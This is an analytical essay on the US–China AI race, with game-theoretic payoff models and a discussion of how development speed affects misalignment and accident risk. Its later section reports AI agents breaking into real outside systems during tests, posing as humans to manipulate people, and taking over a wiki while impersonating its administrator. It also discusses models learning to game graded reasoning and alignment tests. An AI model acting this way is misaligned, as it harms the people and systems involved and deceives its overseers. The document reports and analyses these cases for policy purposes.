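The blogger jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute, told Thompson that Chinese companies believe in AGI and self-improvement more than most people think, though he admitted to being an outlier. He added that the companies see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American work on alignment and security. If so, they may do less safety work of their own even if Beijing never tells them to hurry. The companies' aims are the best evidence that China could start racing, because they would be willing to race if the government changed its mind.

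### What each side makes of the other's motives

*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces how American technology companies have used the race story. One of the co-authors presented much of the material in the Transformer article. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. SB 1047, a Californian bill, would have required safety tests for powerful models. On a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the bill's opponents warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every policy proposal.

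Companies use the story of an AI race with China to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that China doesn't build powerful AI first, while Nvidia wants to sell its chips abroad so that America "wins". This suggests that the race is often an argument for a policy rather than the motive behind it. The article acknowledges that some people who tell the story believe it. Either way, research on American companies can't replace evidence from China about whether it is racing.

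Chinese commentators examined American motives in much the same way during the slowdown debate of September 2026. Chinese readers had heard the warnings about AI themselves. *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a Global Times report on three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, was one of the commentators in Qi's article who saw the slowdown as a way to contain China. Ma predicted that no company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, thought Americans assumed that other countries would treat America as America would treat them. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive development.

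None of these Chinese commentators discussed whether Chinese companies would slow down if American ones did, although Qi's article reports that Amodei called the possibility that China would refuse the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal. The commentary shows that Beijing would have little trust in an American slowdown, at least while its supporters also ask for tighter chip controls, but it doesn't reveal China's own intentions.

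### Two ways to misread the evidence

One mistake is to treat a company's ambition as state policy. Luo Fuli's speech shows that policymakers heard about self-improving AI, but not that they made it a priority. An American company's claims can also mislead officials about China. In 2017, as Transformer recounts, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American spy agencies of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later decided that this was only a sales pitch. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a government may take risks that make a catastrophe more likely if it wrongly believes it is in an arms race. It also notes that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI progress before.

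The opposite mistake is to assume that China's public caution about AI means it is holding back. In November 2026, Qiushi's *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026) warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion, and might even threaten human survival. Qiushi is the Communist Party's theory journal, and according to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on extinction risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Two months earlier, VandeHei had written that the Chinese government did not worry much about rogue AI. But the journal didn't call for slower development, and the warning may reflect only its own view. Ma Jihua's suspicion of American companies applies equally well to Beijing, which could call for caution while its own developers kept going.

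Official documents can't rule out a secret programme, because a published plan wouldn't mention one. The use of chips, money and staff is harder to fake than a written plan.

### Signs that should change a reader's mind

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests that an intelligence service could watch data centres' electricity use, chip smuggling and its effect on export controls, and the most important Chinese researchers and organisations. Given CSET's finding, the list of organisations should include institutes for robotics and brain-inspired AI as well as the well-known model companies.

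| Sign of a state-led race | Other explanation to check first |
|---|---|
| The government takes chips from ordinary users and gives them to one or two frontier developers | Rationing during a general shortage |
| Beijing drops its limits on Nvidia imports and sends the chips to frontier training | Chinese chips can't meet everyday demand |
| State money pays directly for the largest training runs | Subsidised compute for small companies |
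| Several leading companies stop publishing weights at the same time | A need for revenue, or fear of misuse |
| Leading researchers stop publishing and disappear from public view, and travel limits spread to junior staff | Protection against poaching and spying |
| Officials receive an AGI target with a date and a responsible agency | The target means general-purpose AI |
| Regulators exempt frontier developers from safety rules to save time | Deregulation across the whole economy |

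One of these changes should slightly raise a reader's estimate of the chance that China is racing. Three or four within a year would be strong evidence, especially if they involved the same developers. The American debate could itself push China to race. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to do so if the race story becomes widely accepted. At a Shanghai conference in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of America's AI plan made it harder to argue for safety guardrails at home.

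The most informative evidence against the view that China is racing would come after a large increase in its supply of chips, whether from Huawei or Nvidia. If Chinese companies used most of the new compute to serve customers and run machines, and Beijing kept grading its officials on AI adoption, a shortage of chips could no longer explain why China was not racing.

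## Working out whether racing pays

The evidence about China doesn't settle what the United States should do. A country might race even if its rival is holding back, hoping to get too far ahead to catch. If two reckless projects are more dangerous than one, it might hold back even though its rival is racing. The choice depends on how good or bad each outcome would be and how the rival would react. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do, offers a way to work this out, but the reliability of the answer depends on the numbers used.

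### The case for racing at its strongest

In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman 2024). Later that year Dario Amodei, who has since called for a slowdown, wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". Rendall and colleagues report that in August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, asked for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as doing both of these things.

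Katzke and Futerman oppose a race to superintelligence, but one of their examples shows why a sensible government might join one even if it thought superintelligence was dangerous. Suppose American officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it. If they hold back, they see a 20 per cent chance that China will build it and that this will end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. Officials who think those two outcomes equally bad should build, because building halves the risk of disaster. To refute the case for racing, opponents have to dispute these numbers or show that racing changes them.

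Speed might also make war less likely. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection edited by Mitre, Horowitz and colleagues. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when governments can't tell what their rivals have or intend. Getting through it faster would leave less time for miscalculation. Once developed, AGI might also help leaders predict how an opponent would react to sanctions or a blockade.

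Kreps assumes that governments can follow each other's progress, for example through published test results and signs of how much compute each country uses. Countries in a race have good reason to hide both. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, takes the opposite view in the same collection. He thinks the strategic balance could shift within weeks, and that a government afraid of losing its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike first.

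### The payoff tables

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn the choice into a set of payoff tables, starting with the case for racing and then changing one number at a time. Each country either races or doesn't, and a higher number means a better outcome for it. The tables show one country's payoffs, and the rival's are the mirror image.

| Version | Neither races | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races |
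|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2. With catastrophic risk | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. With doubts about decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. With cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Version 1 is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival holds back, a country gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each country therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 2, when they could have had 3 if both had held back.

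In version 2 the value of a mutual race falls from 2 to 1 because of catastrophic risk, which the two philosophers define as the chance of an event that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. They describe five such risks:

- misaligned AGI takes power;
- somebody uses well-aligned AGI to dominate the world;
- a country starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI;
- repeated disruptions wear society down until it collapses;
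- people hand over more and more decisions to AI until they no longer control their own institutions.

Solving the alignment problem would remove only the first of these. The others need laws, agreements and time for institutions to adapt. A race leaves less time for all of this and for technical safety work.

Yet this change doesn't remove the incentive to race. A country still gets 4 instead of 3 by racing against a cautious rival, and 1 instead of 0 by racing against a rival that also races. So proving that a race is dangerous isn't enough to show that a country should stay out of it.

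Version 3 lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is correct if "dominant" means strictly better in every case, but racing is still never worse than holding back. Both choices yield 3 against a cautious rival, but against a racing rival, racing yields 1 and holding back yields 0. A country that took its rival's choice as fixed should therefore still race, unless it was certain that the rival wouldn't.

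Version 4 raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would reduce the risks and bring other benefits, such as joint work on safety techniques. Each country now does better by doing what its rival does, whether that is holding back or racing. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt. But the two philosophers are making a big assumption, that the countries have an agreement they can check and enforce. A country that slows down without one is probably still in version 3.

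### How far restraint must change the rival's behaviour

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recognise that the argument against racing in version 3 depends on how the rival reacts. They argue that a country that races persuades its rival to race too, and that a country that holds back can still use diplomacy and deterrence to keep its rival from racing. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out how large this effect has to be.

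Let *q* be the probability that the rival races if one's own country holds back, and *r* the probability that it races if one's own country races. Holding back brings 3 if the rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races, so its average value is 3 − 3*q*. Racing brings 3 if the rival holds back and 1 if the rival also races, so its average value is 3 − 2*r*. Holding back is therefore better when *q* is less than two-thirds of *r*.

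If China is almost certain to respond to an American race, with *r* at 0.9, holding back is better only if *q* is below 0.6, which means American restraint must cut the chance of a Chinese race by more than a third. Someone who thinks China will race whatever happens would set *q* equal to *r* and favour racing. Someone who thinks China isn't racing now, but would if provoked, might set *q* at 0.3 and *r* at 0.8. Holding back is then worth 2.1 and racing 1.4.

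With *r* still at 0.9, the same calculation gives these limits for *q*:

- 0.27 in version 1;
- 0.57 in version 2;
- 0.60 in version 3;
- 0.76 in version 4.

Catastrophic risk changes the limit a lot and doubts about the winner's prize barely change it, because a rival that nearly always responds leaves little chance of racing alone. In version 4, restraint can be the better choice even if it doesn't influence the rival, as long as the rival's chance of racing is below two-thirds.

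Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of their payoffs to matter, so none of these limits is an estimate. If a mutual race in version 3 were worth 2 instead of 1, the order would stay the same, but *q* would have to be below one-third of *r*. If it were worth 0.3, *q* would only have to be below nine-tenths of *r*. The two-thirds condition is useful mainly because people can't apply it without saying how much they think American behaviour affects Chinese behaviour, which most arguments for and against racing leave out.

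### When a mutual race is worse than defeat

All four versions treat being left behind as the worst outcome. In a footnote, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If a mutual race in version 3 is worth −1, racing has an average value of 3 − 4*r*, and holding back is better whenever *q* is below four-thirds of *r*. With *r* at 0.9, that threshold is 1.2, so holding back is better even if the rival is certain to race.

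This is too simple, because it assumes that a rival racing alone wouldn't cause the catastrophe. A superintelligence that escaped Chinese control would threaten Americans as well, so the value of being left behind should also fall. Holding back against a determined rival makes sense only if it lowers the total danger enough to outweigh the greater chance of losing.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model the choice between racing and pausing. They assume that a country that pauses and still wins does so safely, while one that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, a figure they chose after looking at surveys of AI researchers. They count a safe victory as 1 and defeat in a winner-takes-all contest as 0, then ask how far below 0 a catastrophe would have to be for pausing to be the better choice.

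The formulas give two thresholds for evenly matched countries in a contest where speed matters a lot. A mutual pause is stable if the catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Pausing while the rival races is worthwhile only if the catastrophe is at least 8.9 times as bad. Between those values, each country wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races.

The threshold of 8.9 may seem low to people who fear extinction. It is also very sensitive to how much speed determines the winner. Doubling the model's measure of technological uncertainty, which makes racing less of an advantage, lowers the threshold to about 2.2. Nobody has a good way to measure that uncertainty.

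The model also suggests that if the leading country slows down, its rival may keep racing. Suppose the leader has a 73 per cent chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the leader wants to pause once a catastrophe is 0.4 times as bad as victory is good. The follower doesn't want to pause until a catastrophe is 2.8 times as bad, because a sprint gives it a chance to overtake. With a larger lead, the leader can end up pausing while the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

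Dung also co-wrote this paper, and two of the other co-authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Readers can check the formulas, but the results are not independent support for Dung's earlier conclusions.

### The RAND model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a simpler model for the think tank RAND in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries simultaneously choose between normal and accelerated development, and only one of them gets AGI. The country that gets it receives a benefit *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit *B*, since it can still adopt what the first has invented. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of getting AGI. A country that keeps to normal development while the other accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*.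 If either country accelerates, both lose *c* from the added danger.

Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*. That extra chance is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which the country has to weigh against the cost, *c*. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 4, and accelerating raises the chance from 50 to 70 per cent. The gain is 0.2 times 6, or 1.2. If the cost is below 1.2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate, but above 1.2 they are in a coordination game, where mutual restraint is stable and better for both.

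Mutual acceleration is stable in the coordination game as well. A country that expects its rival to accelerate always does better by accelerating too, because the model applies the full cost *c* as soon as one country accelerates, so the second racer improves its own chances without adding danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two racers might be more dangerous than one. In the example above, if the second racer added more than 1.2 to the cost, holding back would be the better choice even against a racing rival. The assumption that a second racer adds no danger matters more than anything else in the model for a government that believes China is already racing.

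In a second version, the countries choose repeatedly. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does both countries earn ordinary returns from AI. If the chance of AGI is 10 per cent a round, the contest for AGI counts one-ninth as much as those returns. At 50 per cent the two count equally. So if the prize is larger than the danger, restraint becomes harder to maintain as AGI gets closer, which is a reason to negotiate early. The threat of returning to a race can support restraint, but only if each country can see what the other is doing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a related RAND paper, adds risks that build up over time, including misuse and proliferation, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

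The RAND model assumes that both governments see the same risks and rewards, which may not be true of the US and China. If Trump, who put the American lead ahead of new guardrails when he met Xi, thinks the risks are small compared with the rewards, the model predicts that he will race, however large the risks really are.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the beliefs behind the case for racing imply the opposite conclusion. They grant that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. They argue that a race under these conditions would be extremely dangerous for three reasons.

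The most immediate risk of racing is war. A government that expected its rival to gain total military superiority might attack the rival's data centres or chip factories first. The United States could avoid this if China hadn't noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be little reason to race. It could try to keep its AI project secret, but that would be very hard with something so large. China might also hold off because it thought it could win, but that would mean a close race with no time to spare for safety.

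Superintelligence would also be harder to control. To be decisive, it would have to improve so quickly that no rival could keep up, and methods of controlling it would have to improve just as fast. Finally, the few Americans who controlled such a system would also have a decisive advantage over other Americans, so an American victory might destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the countries face a trust dilemma. They value mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, a mutual race at 1 and holding back alone at 0. (Their printed table matches the text only if it lists the second player's payoff first.) With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, which is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could work without perfect verification. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's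 version 4, the threshold is one in three.

The weak point is the value of 2 given to racing alone. Someone who believed that superintelligence would bring lasting security from a hostile power would put the value much higher, and above 10 the trust dilemma turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's example with the 10 and 20 per cent risks has the same difficulty. It counts only loss of control on the American side and leaves out the chances of war and of a seizure of power at home. If adding these brings the total above 20 per cent, racing stops making sense. They give good reasons to think these added risks are large, but they don't estimate them.

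Their argument is still a serious problem for supporters of racing. If supporters expect superintelligence to be powerful enough to defeat China's armed forces, they can't treat losing control of it or provoking China as side issues. They could avoid the problem by expecting a smaller advantage, but they would then have less reason to race.

### Whether AGI would give a decisive advantage

Katzke and Futerman think the advantage would be decisive only if progress were sudden and AI could defeat nuclear deterrence. Both conditions are doubtful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a very advanced system might dominate a country with today's AI without dominating one whose AI is only slightly worse. If progress comes in many small steps, being first to AGI isn't enough without a wide lead. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whom they cite, studied earlier general-purpose technologies and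 think a country is unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly.

A rival could also keep the gap from growing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think states could steal models from today's AI companies, whose security usually reaches only the second or third of five levels on an influential scale. If theft failed, a desperate government might sabotage data centres or attack them with missiles. That would be extremely dangerous, but it could stop the leader from winning.

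The political scientist James Fearon makes the most detailed argument that AGI would not give a country a decisive advantage, in the collection edited by Mitre and colleagues. Fearon argues that neither the United States nor China could conquer the other even if AGI made it many times richer. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. To escape nuclear deterrence, a country would need to destroy nearly all of its rival's weapons in a first strike or stop nearly all of them in flight.

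A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test beforehand, and the defender could add decoys cheaply. Fearon thinks missile defence would be even harder, because an attacker could use missiles that change course unpredictably, underwater drones or bombs smuggled in ahead of time. Cyberattacks on command systems are a newer threat, but countries can keep those systems off outside networks and rely on codes printed on paper.

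If Fearon is right, the payoff tables need another change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of winning because they doubt that it would bring a decisive advantage, but leave the value of losing at 0. A loser that still had a working nuclear deterrent wouldn't be at the winner's mercy. Raising its payoff in version 3 from 0 to 1 makes holding back worth 3 − 2*q*, while racing is still worth 3 − 2*r*. Holding back is then the better choice if it makes the rival even slightly less likely to race. Doubts about decisive advantage hardly mattered when they changed only the winner's payoff, but they greatly strengthen the case against racing once they change the loser's too.

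But nuclear weapons don't protect everything a country cares about. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan, if China got it first. Governments may also act on mistaken beliefs. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, warns that fear of a disarming strike could lead to a preventive attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

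Rapid self-improvement is the most serious challenge to Fearon's view, because it could turn a short lead into a wide gap. Rendall and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey of AI experts, more than half thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Fearon replies that even brilliant designs need factories, supply chains and military training before they change a war. That reply is convincing for submarines and missile defences, but less so for cyberattacks, where software is most of the weapon. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could manipulate the people who control nuclear weapons, although he considers highly effective mind control unlikely.

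Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that an intelligence explosion would raise the risk of losing control, and a country that has lost control of its AI has no advantage to use. A decisive advantage is still possible, but this risk makes the government that raced for it less likely to end up with it.

AGI probably wouldn't let one nuclear power conquer another, though a very fast intelligence explosion could be an exception. A government worried about that case can protect itself by hiding its nuclear forces better, adding decoys and isolating its command systems. Fearon warns that such measures could create nuclear risks of their own, but none requires a country to reach AGI before its rivals.

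## Working out what speed does to misalignment and accident risk

The payoff tables show the danger of a race as one number. Someone comparing real strategies needs to know where the danger comes from, because a policy that reduces one kind of risk may have no effect on another or make it worse.

Misalignment risk grows mainly with how capable the most advanced systems are and how hastily companies build them. A system has to be very capable before its unintended goals could cause a catastrophe, and developers in a hurry have less time to find them. The number of users matters less, since a company could lose control of a model it had never released.

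Operational accidents become more common as people use AI more widely and less carefully. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 decisions. A firm that uses it for 1,000 decisions a day can expect one every ten days, and a country that uses it for 10 million decisions a day can expect 1,000 a day. The harm depends on whether the model is sorting invoices or setting drug doses. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but people may also trust it more and stop checking its work.

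A country could therefore freeze frontier development and still have more accidents every year. The two risks overlap, because haste makes people careless in laboratories and offices, and a misaligned model can do more damage when it has access to more systems. But slowing frontier development mostly reduces misalignment risk, while rules about where and how people use AI mostly reduce accidents.

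### Carlsmith's model of a safe developer

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, set out a simple model of misalignment risk in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far. Its safety range extends up to the most powerful system it could build and deploy safely. The developer is safe as long as its frontier stays inside that range.

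Research on controlling AI widens the safety range. Risk evaluation lets the developer locate the frontier and the edge of the range. Capability restraint is the ability to slow down or stop before the frontier crosses that edge. Carlsmith compares the developer to an expedition in a dark cave full of slime that gives off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime safely and a weak torch for finding it, but they also have to be able to stand still while the slime melts.

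Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this model to argue that racing makes safety research less useful. Much of that research tests models for dangerous abilities, forecasts progress or looks for hidden goals, and a bad result helps only a developer that can stop. They also point out that a safe first AGI might be followed by a stronger, unsafe one, so the frontier has to stay inside the range at every level.

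Carlsmith admits to many simplifications. Capability has more than one dimension, safety is a matter of degree, and a developer that could proceed safely may still choose a dangerous method. The last point is important in a race, because a company can handle a stronger system when it follows all its own procedures than when it is rushing to meet a deadline.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer's safety knowledge grows by *a* units a month through research that takes time. It also grows by *b* for each unit of capability gained, because stronger models are more informative to study. Capability grows by *c* units a month, and each unit of safety knowledge lets the developer handle one unit of capability. If both start at zero, the developer reaches capability *C* after *C*/*c* months, and its safety knowledge is then:

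*aC*/*c* + *bC*

Suppose *a* is 1, *b* is 0.3 and *C* is 24. At *c* = 1, the climb takes 24 months and yields 24 + 7.2 = 31.2 units of safety knowledge, well above the 24 the developer needs. At *c* = 2, it takes 12 months and yields 12 + 7.2 = 19.2 units, which is 4.8 too few. The system and the developer's research skill are the same in both cases, but only the slower climb is safe. The highest safe speed is *a*/(1 − *b*), or about 1.4 units a month.

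The fast developer could stop at 24 and make up the shortfall in 4.8 months. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this "burning a lead" and warns that the lead may be short if everyone is sprinting. In this example, the sprint and the pause together take 16.8 months, as long as climbing at the highest safe speed from the start. The developer's only gain is being ahead while it waits, since it has saved no time and was outside its safety range throughout the sprint.

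Racing probably lowers *a* as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect fierce competition to draw both people and AI systems away from safety research. If *a* falls to 0.8, the fast developer ends up with 16.8 units and needs nine months to catch up.

Doubling the speed is a realistic case. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. This speedup would be harmless in the model if safety research had also become twice as fast, because the ratio of *a* to *c* would be the same. Nobody has measured *a* or *b*, so the example can show only which facts matter.

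### Whether alignment research needs stronger models

Supporters of speed reply that alignment researchers need stronger models to work on. In *The Checklist*, a 2024 essay giving his own views, Sam Bowman of Anthropic wrote that safety work at the company depended largely on access to frontier technology. In the example, this would mean that *b* is large and *a* is small.

| *a* | *b* | Safety knowledge at *c* = 1 | Safety knowledge at *c* = 2 | Safe at capability 24? |
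|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 31.2 | 19.2 | Only at the slower speed |
| 0.1 | 1 | 26.4 | 25.2 | At both speeds |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 9.6 | 8.4 | At neither speed |

Doubling the speed always halves the part that depends on time, so going faster loses little only if *a* is small. But a small *a* isn't enough to justify going fast. In the bottom row, speed makes hardly any difference because the developer is far outside its safety range either way. The highest safe speed there is about 0.14 units a month, and the climb would take 14 years at that pace. Someone who thinks that time contributes little to safety, and that stronger models help only somewhat, should conclude that no commercial pace is safe.

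The reply therefore works only if *b* is close to 1 or higher, meaning that researchers learn nearly everything they need to handle each step up in capability from that step itself. That is a strong assumption. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they do, studying weaker models will leave researchers unprepared, so they would have good reason to want stronger models to study but just as much reason to fear building them.

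A better version of the reply is that stronger models can do the research themselves. *AI for AI safety*, another essay in Carlsmith's series, argues for putting as much frontier AI labour as possible into safety. Suppose the monthly gain from research rises with capability and equals *C*/12. By the time capability reaches 24, research has added 24 units at *c* = 1 and 12 units at *c* = 2, the same totals as before. Doubling the speed still halves the contribution, because the AI researchers have half as long to work at each capability level.

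AI researchers do change the best time to slow down. On these assumptions, at a steady *c* = 1, the last quarter of the climb supplies 10.5 of the 24 units of safety knowledge. A developer that runs at *c* = 2 up to capability 18 and at *c* = 1 from there finishes in 15 months with about 24.5 units, just enough. This is the strongest argument for going fast now, but it depends on three conditions. Systems at the early levels have to be too weak to cause a catastrophe, because the developer is outside its safety range for most of the climb. The developer's tests have to show where the danger begins. And it has to be able to slow down at that point, which is hardest with a rival close behind.

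### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that can gain speed by skipping precautions. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

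A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill largely decides the race and skipping precautions gains little. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and µ | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
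|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information increases the danger because teams can see when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows only its own skill cuts precautions if it is weak. When teams also know each other's skill, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between teams, which leaves it just fast enough to make the second team give up. At full enmity (*e* = 1), it accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster with a lead of 0.3 and takes every precaution with a lead of 1.

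Full information about rivals is sometimes safer than teams knowing only about themselves, as in the third row, where enmity is moderate and teams gain a lot by skipping precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams should share more in such cases and keep more secret when enmity is high or skill matters more.

The result counts against Kreps's hope that governments could race more safely if they were able to follow each other's progress. A leader that knows its lead is narrow has a reason to cut corners on safety. But the conditions in the safest column can't be achieved, because companies know their own test results. The model also leaves out agreements and inspections, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can hinder trust. Their finding about enmity is more useful to a government, because reducing enmity lowers the risk or leaves it at zero, whatever the teams know.

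Secrecy already makes outside checks harder. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had extensive access to company data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which left outsiders with less to check. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers, which may well be true.

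### The state of alignment in late 2026

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) wrote in November 2025 that he considered most current models pretty well aligned but was very worried about future ones. Anthropic later raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

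METR published its review of that rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk from the July models was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

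In Carlsmith's terms, Anthropic was safe because its frontier was still low, and nobody had shown that its safety range was wide. The faster models improve, the sooner that kind of safety disappears. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

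The incidents of 2026 are harder to classify. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. According to a critic's list in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic first told Congress that the faulty set-up was a better explanation than misaligned goals, then retreated from that position. The faulty connection was an operational accident, but correcting it doesn't settle whether a well-aligned model would have noticed and stopped.

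*AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes two other incidents that are harder to blame on a faulty set-up alone, because the agents posed as people. In tests of Claude Mythos 5 by Britain's AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities and used them to try to manipulate people. Anthropic planned a separate alignment assessment of that incident. In the other incident, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to work together on tasks and posed as its administrator.

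Moody objects that calling AI agents "rogue" treats software as if it were human and hides other problems. His objection to the word is reasonable, but companies need to prevent the behaviour whatever they call its cause.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that by September the incidents and the faster pace of progress had convinced a number of researchers and industry leaders that the risk of losing control of AI was urgent enough to justify slowing down soon. Opinions are weaker evidence than published tests, but people inside the companies know about models that the public can't use. In July, for example, Anthropic ran its most capable model only internally. METR's two reviews cover July's models, so we can't assume their "low" rating applies to December's.

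*Anthropic Risk Report*, by Mowshowitz, lists careless mistakes that Anthropic, a frontier developer, disclosed in August. They include training directly on misaligned behaviour and leaving unrestricted agents unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic had also let its grading in training influence the reasoning that models write out before they answer. A model graded on its reasoning may learn to write what graders like, which makes the reasoning less useful for catching bad intentions. The list doesn't prove that haste caused these mistakes, but more time for checking ought to prevent mistakes of this kind.

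The companies have also acted as if speed matters. OpenAI said on 18 August that it would slow development while it overhauled its training systems, after an agent under test had hacked the AI company Hugging Face (X-Risk Daily, *X-Risk Weekly*, 2026). Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training to improve safety. She also warns that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that training may simply teach models to do well on alignment tests. A government that waits for a reliable measurement before slowing down may therefore wait too long.

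### Four questions for every strategy

1. **Does it speed up the frontier?** Count the money, chips and skilled people that a policy moves into training more capable models, and any that it takes away from safety research. Include the effect on the rival's speed. A policy that leaves American companies' pace unchanged but frightens Beijing into a crash programme still raises misalignment risk.

2. **Does it widen the use of AI in dangerous settings?** The number of users says little by itself. What matters is how much harm the worst likely mistake would do and whether a person could catch it in time. Armed forces are the obvious case, but power grids and hospitals belong here too.

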